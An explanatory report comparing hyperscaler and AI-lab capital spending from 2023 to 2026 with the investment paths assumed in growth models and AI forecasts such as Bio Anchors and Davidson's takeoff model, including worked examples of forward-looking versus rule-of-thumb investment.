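# AI capital spending from 2023 to 2026 compared with the predictions of growth models

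## Two ways to decide how much to invest, and how to tell them apart

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, as opposed to running costs. In artificial intelligence (AI), these assets are mainly chips, servers, the buildings that house them and the equipment that powers them. They supply compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Compute can be measured in operations (FLOP) or in money. Growth models are mathematical descriptions of how an economy expands, and several published between 2020 and 2025 include a path for this spending over time.

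Some of those paths are very far from what companies have invested. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined 2025 capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion. These five are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the optimal worldwide AI investment for the same year in one model was $25 trillion. The first figure includes Amazon's warehouses and the second includes the whole world's AI research, but these differences in coverage can hardly explain a factor of 65. Perhaps the companies invest far too little, the model leaves out something that matters to them, or they do not set their budgets in the way the model assumes.

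### A fixed rule and a chosen path

Rule-of-thumb investment follows a fixed formula, such as a share of revenue or last year's budget plus a constant percentage. The best-known formula in growth theory dates from 1956, when Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, assumed that "the fraction of output saved is a constant s". Whatever society saves becomes new capital. In the textbook version, which Azzimonti, Krusell, McKay and Mukoyama set out in *The Solow model*, the capital stock moves from year to year like this:

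next year's capital = (1 − δ) × this year's capital + s × this year's output

Here δ is the depreciation rate, the share of capital that wears out in a year. The formula includes nothing about the future. Capital gradually approaches the level at which new investment just replaces what wears out, even if no one has planned for it. In *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, de La Grandville (2007) writes that economists always considered Solow's model central to descriptive growth theory, but argues that it also belongs to the theory of optimal growth.

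Forward-looking investment is spending chosen by weighing expected returns against cost, so it changes when expectations change. *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) gave the idea its first full treatment by asking how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey credited John Maynard Keynes with a short way to find the answer. If a nation plans to save £100 this year but saves £99, it reaches every later stage of its plan about a hundredth of a year late, including the state of greatest attainable enjoyment, which Ramsey called "bliss". The loss from the delay is about a hundredth of the difference between a year of bliss and a year of enjoyment at the present level. The nation is saving the right amount when that loss equals the enjoyment it would get from spending the extra pound now.

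Cass and Koopmans turned this approach into the standard optimizing growth model in the 1960s. A company faces a simpler version of the same problem. It should keep buying capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its own depreciation and the return investors require.

### One company and one piece of news

Suppose a company owns capital of 100, a quarter of which wears out each year. Its revenue is 250, and it invests 10% of that, or 25, which replaces the worn-out capital. Revenue is proportional to z^(2/3)K^(1/3), where z is productivity and K is capital, the form that Wachter and Wachter use for the AI sector. A revenue of 250 keeps the arithmetic easy, but under their other assumptions it would be about 120. The company then learns that its productivity will double from next year.

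The return on the last unit of capital is proportional to (z/K)^(2/3), so when z doubles, K must also double to bring the return back to its old level. The best capital stock is therefore 200. A forward-looking company that can expand without friction will have 75 left after this year's wear, so it invests 125 at once and then 50 a year for replacement. A company that always invests 10% of revenue invests 25 in the year of the news, because its revenue has not changed yet. The next year, higher productivity raises its revenue by 59%, to 397, and the company invests about 40.

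| Year | Forward-looking: capital | Investment | Revenue | 10% rule: capital | Investment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (news) | 100 | 125 | 250 | 100 | 25 | 250 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 500 | 100 | 40 | 397 |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 500 | 115 | 42 | 415 |
| 3 | 200 | 50 | 500 | 128 | 43 | 430 |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 500 | 178 | 48 | 481 |

Both companies approach capital of 200, revenue of 500 and investment of 50, because 10% happens to be the right share of revenue for them to invest once they have stopped growing. The rule slows the company that follows it, which is still 22 short of the best capital stock after ten years. An observer can therefore tell the two companies apart only during the transition.

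During the transition, the two companies differ in four observable ways, including the level and timing of their spending. The forward-looking company's capital intensity, its capex divided by its revenue, jumps from 10% to 50% in the year of the news, while the rule-following company's stays at 10%. The forward-looking company invests one year before the extra revenue arrives, and the rule-following company invests only after it has come in.

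The two budgets also respond differently to news. The announcement brings in no sales, but it makes one budget five times as large and does not change the other. Bad news should work in the same way. If the company had learned that productivity would rise by only half, it would have invested 75 instead of 125. This kind of evidence is useful because it does not require knowing the right level of spending.

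Finally, the spending paths have different shapes. After a single piece of good news, spending is front-loaded, at 125, 50 and 50. Under the revenue rule, it steps up and then climbs slowly. A company that added 50% to last year's budget would spend 25, 38, 56 and 84, and its annual dollar increases would keep growing for as long as it followed that rule.

### What can blur the signs

The spike of 125 assumes that a company can more than double its capital in a year at the usual price. In practice, expanding quickly brings extra costs, called adjustment costs, such as those of rush orders or waiting for a power connection. Economists usually assume that these costs rise with the square of the amount added, so installing equipment in two equal yearly batches incurs half the extra cost of installing it all at once. Companies facing such costs invest gradually. *Comparative statics with adjustment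 costs and the Le Chatelier principle* (2022) also describes later work in which adjustment costs take other forms and investment comes in lumps.

Suppose the company closes a third of the gap between its actual and its best capital stock each year, the pace that Wachter and Wachter assume for their projections from 2029. It now spends 58 in the year of the news, then 56, then 54, and gradually falls to 50. Its budget still jumps in the year of the news, but by 33 instead of 100. If the figures were noisy or the date of the news were uncertain, the two companies would look much alike.

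*Instabilities in large economies* (2014) applies the same gap-closing formula to production levels and attributes it either to adjustment costs or to a precautionary rule of thumb used by firms that fear they have misjudged future prices. Slow adjustment alone is therefore weak evidence of how a company decides how much to invest.

Wachter and Wachter point out that, with the standard form of adjustment costs, spending follows a decelerating path after a single piece of news, whatever the speed of adjustment. Actual AI spending has accelerated, which counts against the simplest forward-looking account, in which companies learned one thing and have been catching up with it ever since. The acceleration is not evidence that companies follow a rule, because forward-looking companies may have kept receiving news.

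Suppose the company hears every year that productivity will double again the next year. A forward-looking company without frictions then invests 125, 250 and 500 in successive years, on revenue of 250, 500 and 1,000. Someone who saw only its accounts would conclude that it followed a rule, but couldn't tell whether the rule was to double the budget every year or to invest 50% of revenue.

A constant share can be the best choice even without a run of good news. In *Dynamic optimization*, another chapter of the textbook by Azzimonti and colleagues, a consumer with perfect foresight divides output between consumption and capital that lasts one period. With logarithmic utility, a common assumption, the best share to save doesn't depend on the capital stock or productivity. Over a long horizon, it settles at capital's exponent in the production function times the weight on next year's well-being.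 With an exponent of one-third and a weight of 0.96, that is 32% of output every year. The example is a special case, but it shows that a steady ratio of investment to revenue is weak evidence of unthinking behavior.

Rivalry distorts the level of spending. Suppose two companies like the one above share a market that will have room for 100 more units of capital. If each expects to win all of it, each invests 125 and together they spend 250, although 150 would cover the new capacity and both companies' replacement needs. Some spending may also aim at keeping existing customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the capex of cloud companies as "partly defensive", since a company that holds back may lose business clients and partnerships with AI developers. Such a company plans ahead as carefully as any other, but its spending depends on its fear of rivals as well as on what it expects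 from the technology.

### Forward-looking, correct and socially best

Spending is forward-looking if a company chose it based on a forecast, even if that forecast turns out to be wrong. If productivity never doubles, the company that invested 125 owns twice the capital it needs and earns 315 instead of 500. Unless it can sell the surplus, it will buy nothing for two years while the equipment wears out. Forecasts can fail even under rational expectations, the assumption that people make the best possible forecast from all the information they have. Wachter and Wachter therefore treat investment data as evidence of the productivity gain that managers expect, and they allow that managers may be collectively mistaken, as in the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s.

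Spending can be forward-looking and correct without being best for society. Suppose that for every dollar the company earns from extra capital, other people gain 50 cents, perhaps because rivals copy its methods. The company ignores those 50 cents and stops when its capital reaches 200. Someone who counted them would build capital up to about 367 and invest 292 in the first year instead of 125. If the extra capital harmed other people instead, the best level for society would be below 200.

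Economists call this imagined decision-maker a social planner, who chooses all spending in a model to maximize the welfare of a representative household. Under perfect competition, and with no effects on bystanders, market outcomes match the planner's choice, so economists can sometimes model a market by solving the planner's problem. Torul (2026), in *Welfare*, lists what breaks this equivalence: taxes that distort prices, effects on others that nobody pays for, missing markets, contracts that no one can enforce, and market power. At least two of these seem clearly present in AI, where a few very large companies do much of the building and research findings spread to competitors.

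The $25 trillion is a planner's figure. *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI's paper on the model, presents the planner's solution as a benchmark for an economy with minimal frictions. The paper says this solution might be a reasonable forecast if the key markets are competitive, but that spillovers from research could bias it substantially upward. Potlogea and Ho add that they wanted qualitative insights from the model, not precise predictions. The planner's optimum is therefore not a forecast of what a market will do, and a gap between it and actual investment does not by itself show that either the companies or the model are wrong.

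Ramsey met the same difficulty in 1928. In his numerical example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it, a rate he admitted was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest".

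## What companies spent on AI infrastructure from 2023 to 2026

The five hyperscalers together spent $150 billion on capex in 2023 and plan to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026. Their combined capex is the most useful single measure of AI investment because they do most of the building and publish accounts every quarter.

The table below gives this spending in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Wachter and Wachter, who compiled them in June 2026 from company filings and earnings calls. The second column for 2026 replaces Wachter and Wachter's forecasts with the companies' own published forecasts (guidance) as of late October, after third-quarter results. Fitzgerald (2026) collected this guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* for every company except Oracle, so Oracle's figure is still the June estimate.

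| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June) | 2026 (October) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

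The five companies' total spending barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. In 2023, Amazon cut its spending by $11 billion, which the other four companies partly offset by raising theirs by a total of $6 billion.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have already spent most of what they expect to spend in 2026. They spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third, and their guidance implies another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth. That guidance may prove too low, mainly because of Amazon. The cash flows in Amazon's third-quarter release (Amazon, 2026) imply net purchases of property and equipment of $211 billion over the twelve months to September. Amazon spent nearly $79 billion in the third quarter, including finance leases, but its guidance of $220 billion for the year leaves only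 $40 billion to $50 billion for the fourth.

The figures for 2027 are much less certain because no company has published formal guidance. Amazon and Alphabet have said only that they will spend considerably more. Wachter and Wachter based their $1,090 billion estimate on contracts, leases and revenue forecasts, and some of their steps are rough. For example, to check Amazon's figure, they assume that an AI data center costs $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt of power capacity. The same paper cites estimates by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that come to about $41 billion per gigawatt, including chips and networking equipment. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies other than Oracle will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

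### Why growth in 2026 can be 98% or 67%

Wachter and Wachter calculate that their 2026 total of $755 billion is 98% above the 2025 total. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), in *Tech*, a note for the research firm CreditSights, expected the top five hyperscalers to spend about $750 billion in 2026, 67% more than in 2025. The growth rates differ mainly because the sources use different figures for 2025. The CreditSights rate implies that the companies spent about $450 billion that year, nearly $70 billion more than in the table.

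Part of the gap comes from mismatched reporting years. Wachter and Wachter use financial years for 2025 and calendar years for 2026. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so for these two companies the comparison covers 18 months of growth instead of 12. Based on the quarterly figures in their appendix, Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025, compared with $65 billion in its financial year, and Oracle spent about $34 billion, compared with $21 billion. Using the calendar-year figures raises the 2025 total to $413 billion and lowers growth to 83%.

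Finance leases probably explain the rest. A finance lease is a rental so close to a purchase that accountants record the asset on the tenant's books. Microsoft includes new finance leases in the capex it announces to investors and in its guidance for 2026. The line that Wachter and Wachter take from its cash-flow statement leaves them out, although they write that it includes them. For the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft announced capex of $41 billion and listed $35.8 billion of cash payments separately from $5.6 billion of finance leases. The $65 billion for 2025 therefore leaves out the finance leases that the 2026 forecast includes.

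Counting finance leases can substantially change a company's capex figures. Microsoft's cash spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $39.4 billion, more than double the amount a year earlier, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the results. With finance leases, the quarter's capex was $45.2 billion. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that this figure was about $35 billion a year earlier, so it grew by only about 30%. The difference is small for Amazon. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives its third-quarter capex as $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald reports $78.7 billion with finance leases.

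| How 2025 is measured | 2025 total | Growth to $755 billion | Growth to $795 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial years for Microsoft and Oracle | $381 billion | 98% | 109% |
| Calendar years for all five | $413 billion | 83% | 92% |
| Calendar years, plus Microsoft's finance leases | about $450 billion | 68% | 77% |

The last column uses the midpoint of the October guidance. The bottom row is the fairest comparison, although its 2025 total is based on the CreditSights growth rate rather than a sum of filings.

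An accounting change has since made Microsoft's spending look smaller. From July 2026, the company assumes that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease is much like a purchase if it covers the building's whole life. If the building lasts 25 years, the same lease is more like rent, so accountants class it as an operating lease and leave it out of capex. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the July edition of Fitzgerald's series, describes how this lowered Microsoft's guidance from $190 billion to $175 billion while its plans stayed the same. The further cut to $170 billion in October reflected lower expected spending, because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reports that Microsoft expects to spend over $50 billion in the fourth quarter, which fits that total. Adding back the $15 billion of reclassified leases brings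 the five firms' capex for 2026 to about $810 billion, 80% more than in 2025.

### Warehouses, satellites and dearer memory

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). D'Innocenzio puts Amazon's 2025 capex at $128 billion, net of about $3.5 billion that Amazon received from equipment sales and incentives.

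Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for an average of 44% of the company's capex over the past ten years. Much of the rest went into warehouses and delivery. AWS's share was 89% in the second quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald puts it at 73% for the third quarter, although his dollar figures work out to 65%.

Including Amazon's warehouses in capex understates the growth in AI spending. If AWS had its average share of Amazon's capex in 2022, Amazon spent about $36 billion outside AWS that year. At an AWS share of about 80% in 2026, that spending comes to $44 billion. The five firms' combined capex has grown 5.1-fold since 2022 with Amazon's non-AWS spending and about 6.3-fold without it. The second figure still includes some non-AI spending, since AWS and its competitors also run ordinary websites and databases.

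Higher prices raise spending without adding compute. Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, reports that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of Microsoft's original $190 billion plan. Amazon raised its forecast by $20 billion in July and blamed the cost of memory. Together these amounts are nearly 6% of five-firm capex for 2026. Wachter and Wachter don't adjust for inflation, and they put the general rise in prices between 2024 and 2027 at 8% to 12%. That is small compared with the growth in total spending, which has more than tripled since 2024, but a model that measures compute in operations requires the number of chips the money bought.

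### Builders outside the five

The largest omission among American companies is CoreWeave, which builds data centers and rents out the chips inside them. Wachter and Wachter put its capex at $3.4 billion in 2023, $9.6 billion in 2024 and $21.5 billion in 2025, including equipment that suppliers such as Nvidia financed. The AI developer xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026, spent $0.5 billion, $5.6 billion and $12.7 billion in the same years. With three smaller data-center companies, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, the total outside the five was about $41 billion in 2025.

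For 2026, Wachter and Wachter forecast about $95 billion for this group. They attribute $40 billion of it to xAI, whose spending would have to grow rapidly during the year to reach that amount, since it spent $7.7 billion in the first quarter. Adding the group's forecast to the October guidance gives about $890 billion.

This addition doesn't double-count spending, even though the hyperscalers are among CoreWeave's customers. When Microsoft or Meta buys computing time from CoreWeave, it records the payment as an operating cost, and only CoreWeave records the chip purchase as capex. Wachter and Wachter leave Applied Digital and Hut 8 out of the $41 billion because both lease buildings they own to AI companies, and a tenant with a finance lease may include the same building in its own capex.

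The capex total omits some assets because of how companies finance them. Meta has put up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors' share, about $33 billion, isn't counted in Meta's capex. Oracle's customers often pay for chips in advance or bring their own. Wachter and Wachter estimate that, at the height of construction, the equipment in Oracle's data centers could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle's reported capex suggests.

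Alphabet has begun to sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, directly to customers. Alphabet records chips it makes for sale as inventory, so their cost never enters its capex. They count as investment only when a customer buys them. Alphabet expects most of the revenue from its first large contracts of this kind in 2027, so five-firm capex may leave out more of the construction that year than it did before.

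These totals also exclude Chinese companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Even the $890 billion therefore covers only American companies, although they spend part of it abroad.

### Compute that the AI labs rent

OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous amounts of compute but have mostly rented it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave the clearest view of this arrangement when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

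That quarterly cost amounts to about $22 billion a year. Adding it to five-firm capex would count some spending twice, because Anthropic pays much of it to Amazon, Google and Microsoft to use machines that are already in their capex. Suppose a cloud company builds a data center for $40 billion in 2026 and rents it to a lab for $12 billion a year over five years. Adding the cloud company's $40 billion of capex to the lab's $60 billion of operating costs gives $100 billion, although the data center cost only $40 billion to build.

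There are two consistent ways to count spending on compute. Capex counts compute when its owner buys it. The other method counts what users pay for compute as they use it, including a charge for the machines that companies own and use themselves. The two totals would be fairly close in a steady state, but they differ greatly in a boom.

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year, and infer from this that the five companies owned about $620 billion of it in 2022. Adding each year's capex and subtracting the value lost gives a rough estimate of $900 billion at the start of 2026. That capital loses about $225 billion of its value in 2026. If investors also require a 10% return, using it for the year costs about $315 billion, compared with capex of $795 billion. Capex is much higher because the companies will use most of the equipment they buy in 2026 mainly in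 later years.

The labs' long-term commitments are even harder to assign to a single year. Forlini puts Anthropic's at $542 billion to $567 billion. About $417 billion of this is for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting one to 20 years, and the rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of it, or about $441 billion. Both totals cover multiple years, and much of the money will repay suppliers for capex they have already made or are about to make. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, for example, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and cover chips that SpaceX owns.

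OpenAI's commitments overlap with capex in the same way. OpenAI has agreed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity with Amazon's Trainium chips, starting in 2027, according to an Amazon release quoted by Wachter and Wachter. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per gigawatt, that would require about $80 billion of buildings and equipment, or less if Trainium chips are cheaper than the usual ones. Amazon would buy all of it and include it in its capex, while OpenAI would record its payments as operating costs over many years.

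Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, which then pays them for compute. Buying shares is a financial investment, not capex, so the total for capex should also exclude the money that labs raise from investors.

The division between builders and renters is starting to become less clear. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will equip data centers that other companies run for it. It has signed five-year leases with payments of $125.2 billion, excluding interest, and in some cases it will buy the chips itself. Chips that a lab buys for its own use belong in total AI investment, since no hyperscaler has paid for them. From 2027, estimates of that total may therefore have to include the labs' own capex, but still exclude what they pay for rented machines.

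### Checks against chip sales and the national accounts

Nvidia makes most of the chips in these data centers, so its sales provide a check on the buyers' spending figures. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centers, according to *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026). That puts data-center sales at about $108 billion for the quarter.

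On the buyers' side, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $210 billion in almost the same quarter. Oracle and the smaller builders add about $40 billion, assuming they spent a quarter of their annual forecasts, which brings the total to about $250 billion. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical budget on servers and networking equipment, and Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capital budget on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If equipment typically accounts for 70% of spending, the companies together bought about $175 billion of it.

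Nvidia's sales would then be about 60% of that amount. This is plausible, because the companies also buy memory and ordinary servers, and Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips. The share they actually spent on Nvidia products must be lower, since Nvidia also sells to governments, other companies and foreign buyers. This check is too rough to confirm the capex figures to within $50 billion, but it would have revealed a large mismatch if most of the spending had gone to warehouses.

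Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, while the four companies' capex rose by 84%, so chips seem to be taking a growing share of the budget. Microsoft's accounts fit this pattern, with short-lived assets rising from two-thirds of capex in the second quarter to three-quarters in the third.

Computing power has grown faster than either. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The five firms' capex has grown by 60% to 80% a year by CreditSights' measure. If chips took a constant share of capex, each dollar bought roughly 40% to 50% more computing power each year. Higher memory prices have therefore slowed the fall in the price of compute but not stopped it. A model calibrated on operations will have a considerably higher growth rate for the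 same period than one calibrated on dollars.

Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US real GDP over the year to the end of 2025, or about 0.4 percentage points. Five-firm capex rose by $155 billion between 2024 and 2025, which equals about 0.5% of US GDP. The two figures are similar, though they need not match exactly, because the national accounts adjust for inflation and exclude data centers abroad.

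Wachter and Wachter also compare the five firms' capex with all US private fixed investment, and find that it rises from 3.3% of the total in 2022 to 13.7% in 2026. The 2026 figure is slightly too high for the capex they assume, because they project that total investment will grow by only about $100 billion that year while the five firms' capex grows by $374 billion. All other investment would have to shrink by more than $270 billion. If it stayed level instead, the share would be about 13%.

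### Spending as a share of output

Growth models usually express investment as a share of output, either of one country's GDP or of gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. The next table uses Wachter and Wachter's figures for US GDP, except for 2023, which they omit and where the table uses about $27.7 trillion. The GWP figures are rounded, use market exchange rates, and rise from about $101 trillion in 2022 to $125 trillion in 2026.

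| Year | Five-firm capex | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 0.20% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 0.33% |
| 2026 (October guidance) | $795 billion | 2.5% | 0.64% |

The US share is American companies' worldwide spending divided by US GDP. If a fifth of the spending in 2026 took place abroad, the domestic share would be 2% instead of 2.5%. Including xAI, CoreWeave and the smaller builders raises the 2.5% to 2.8%, with spending abroad still counted.

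How spending is measured also affects the comparison with earlier booms. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, and conclude that AI spending was still just below that level in 2025. If AI spending is counted by calendar year and includes Microsoft's finance leases, the 2025 total is about $450 billion, which is also 1.5% of GDP. AI investment therefore probably reached the telecommunications peak a year earlier than their table suggests.

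Gross world product (GWP) is a better denominator for worldwide spending, but the five-firm total then leaves out other companies' spending. Adding the smaller American builders brings the 2026 share to 0.71% of GWP. Each additional $100 billion from Chinese or other companies would add 0.08 percentage points, so even a large omission would leave the total near 1%. The choice of exchange rate matters more. Economists often convert national incomes at purchasing-power parity, which values the same goods at the same prices everywhere. On that basis, GWP is above $200 trillion, and five-firm capex in 2026 is less than 0.4% of it.

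Models that treat compute as a yearly expense rather than a purchase of lasting equipment should be compared with the cost of using the compute. That cost is $315 billion, or about 0.25% of gross world product (GWP) at market exchange rates. By comparison, the planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is about 21% of that year's GWP.

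## Forecasts that let spending follow a fixed rule

Some forecasts of AI progress take spending growth as given. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. It estimates when someone will be able to afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists three trends that bring this date closer: better algorithms, cheaper computation and a growing willingness to spend. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach in the Full Takeoff Model, a growth model in which AI gradually takes over tasks in research and the wider economy.

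In both forecasts, the author chose the growth rates of spending in advance and did not model companies comparing expected returns with costs. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, calls his assumptions about investment "hacky" and lists the omission of incentives among the model's limitations.

### Cotra's rule for the largest training run

A training run is the computation that produces a new AI model. Cotra's rule covers only the compute for the single most expensive run. Its cost doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, and then grows by 3% a year along with the economy. She starts from $1 billion in 2025, so until the cap:

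cost in year t = $1 billion × 2^((t − 2025) / 2.5)

This gives $1.3 billion in 2026 and $4 billion in 2030. The cost reaches the cap, about $200 billion, in the mid-2040s.

Cotra derived the growth rate from a judgment about incentives. She estimated how much companies would pay for a whole project to build transformative AI, and how much of that they would spend on compute for the final run. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, which reviews this derivation, gives a doubling time of two years between 2025 and 2040, though it also mentions 2.5 years. The difference is still small in 2026, when the shorter doubling time gives $1.4 billion. The review objects that $1 billion in 2025 seems too high. It also argues that Cotra's path is an upper bound rather than a middle estimate, because she assumed companies would clearly see the reward for building such a system.

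Cotra's forecast applies the fixed rule only from 2025, after a period of much faster growth in spending. In 2020 she guessed that the largest unpublished training run had cost between $2 million and $8 million. To reach $1 billion in 2025, the cost of the largest run had to multiply by 2.6 to 3.5 each year.

### Davidson's rule and the moment of wake-up

Davidson expects spending to speed up partway through his forecast, when companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential and start expanding their investment as fast as they can. His best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

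The cost of the largest run is the world's spending on compute multiplied by the share of the world's compute that the run uses. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that after wake-up worldwide spending grows at 22% a year and the share grows at 75%, so the cost of the run grows at 97%. He can add the two rates because they compound continuously instead of once a year. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^g each year.

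| Quantity | Continuous rate | Multiple per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: cost of the largest run, before the cap | 28% | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
| Davidson: worldwide spending on compute | 22% | 1.25 | 3.2 years |
| Davidson: largest run's share of the world's compute | 75% | 2.12 | 11 months |
| Davidson: cost of the largest run | 97% | 2.64 | 9 months |

The 75% figure is less certain than it appears in the table. In the detailed discussion behind it, Davidson's "wild guess" is that the share grows tenfold every two years or so, a continuous rate of about 110%. The shorter report has the share tripling each year but lists the growth rate as 72%, which would only double it. If the share tripled each year, the cost of the largest run would grow by a factor of 3.7 a year instead of 2.6.

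Either way, the fast phase is short. Davidson doubts that one run could use more than about 10% of the world's compute, and expects the share to be a tenth to a hundredth of that by 2030. Once a run's share reaches the ceiling, its cost can grow only as fast as worldwide spending, by a factor of 1.25 a year. Worldwide spending stops outgrowing the economy at 10% of GWP, which limits a single run to 1% of GWP. Cotra caps a run at about a quarter of that.

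The 22% is an estimate of how fast chip production can grow each year. Davidson assumes that after wake-up buyers would want more chips than factories can supply, so he looked at industries that had expanded about as fast as they could. The revenue of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, had grown at 14% to 29%. Munitions output in the Second World War had mostly grown at 20% to 45%, but chips have a more complicated supply chain. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build, and doubling the number of factories over that period would increase output by 14% to 35% a year. Davidson turned this evidence into three ranges, 15–30%, 20–30% and 10–25%, and averaged their midpoints. He would have been surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%.

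Because the limit is physical, his "spending" stands for the number of chips. If demand pushes up chip prices, actual spending rises without changing his figure.

### The cost of the largest run

Cotra's starting level was too high, but within a factor of about three. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Professional forecasters did much worse. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong records. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and the tournament forecasts imply that the cost would then double only every 8.4 years. These forecasts were already too low by 2023, although the participants made them two years after Cotra made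 hers.

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with measurements from Epoch AI, which show that companies' spending on training the most advanced models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Cotra's forecast has roughly that growth rate during its early boom, but only 1.32-fold a year after 2025. If the training cost has kept growing 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4.5's $400 million, it is about $1 billion in 2026 and will pass $4 billion in 2027, three years earlier than in Cotra's forecast.

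Davidson's figures before wake-up give a similar result. He put the largest training run in 2022, for Google's PaLM model, at about $10 million and expected about $4 billion in 2030, in line with Cotra. That is 400-fold growth in eight years, or 2.1 times a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2025 would cost only about $95 million, a quarter of what GPT-4.5 cost.

Davidson's rate after wake-up, growth of 2.6 times a year, is much closer to what Epoch AI measured, but extending the past trend would have done about as well. In a slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he reports that spending on the largest runs had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times, over the previous decade. He expected growth of about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling each year, during the period in which AI goes from automating 20% of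 tasks to all of them, because companies would run into limits on their budgets and on the supply of chips. The match at 2.6 is therefore weak evidence of a wake-up, since spending on the largest runs was already growing at a similar rate.

### Chip sales and the 22%

Worldwide spending is a harder test of the chip-production limit. In 2022, Davidson put the market for AI chips at about $20 billion. At 22% a year, it grows by a factor of e^(0.22 × 4), or 2.4, in four years, so his rule gives about $48 billion in 2026. This estimate is generous because it applies the 22% rate starting in 2022, as if wake-up had already happened.

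Nvidia alone sold about $108 billion of data-center products in its latest quarter. If those sales doubled at a steady pace over the year, they totaled about $340 billion over the last four quarters. That is seven times what the rule gives and 17 times the 2022 market, so the market has roughly doubled every year since 2022.

Davidson's $20 billion was a rough figure, but no plausible error in it could explain a gap this large. The five hyperscalers' capex provides a more reliable starting figure and shows a similar gap. If their $155 billion in 2022 had grown at 22%, they would be spending $374 billion in 2026, less than half of what they plan. Much of the 2022 total went on warehouses and ordinary servers, so their AI spending alone has exceeded the rule's forecast by a wider margin.

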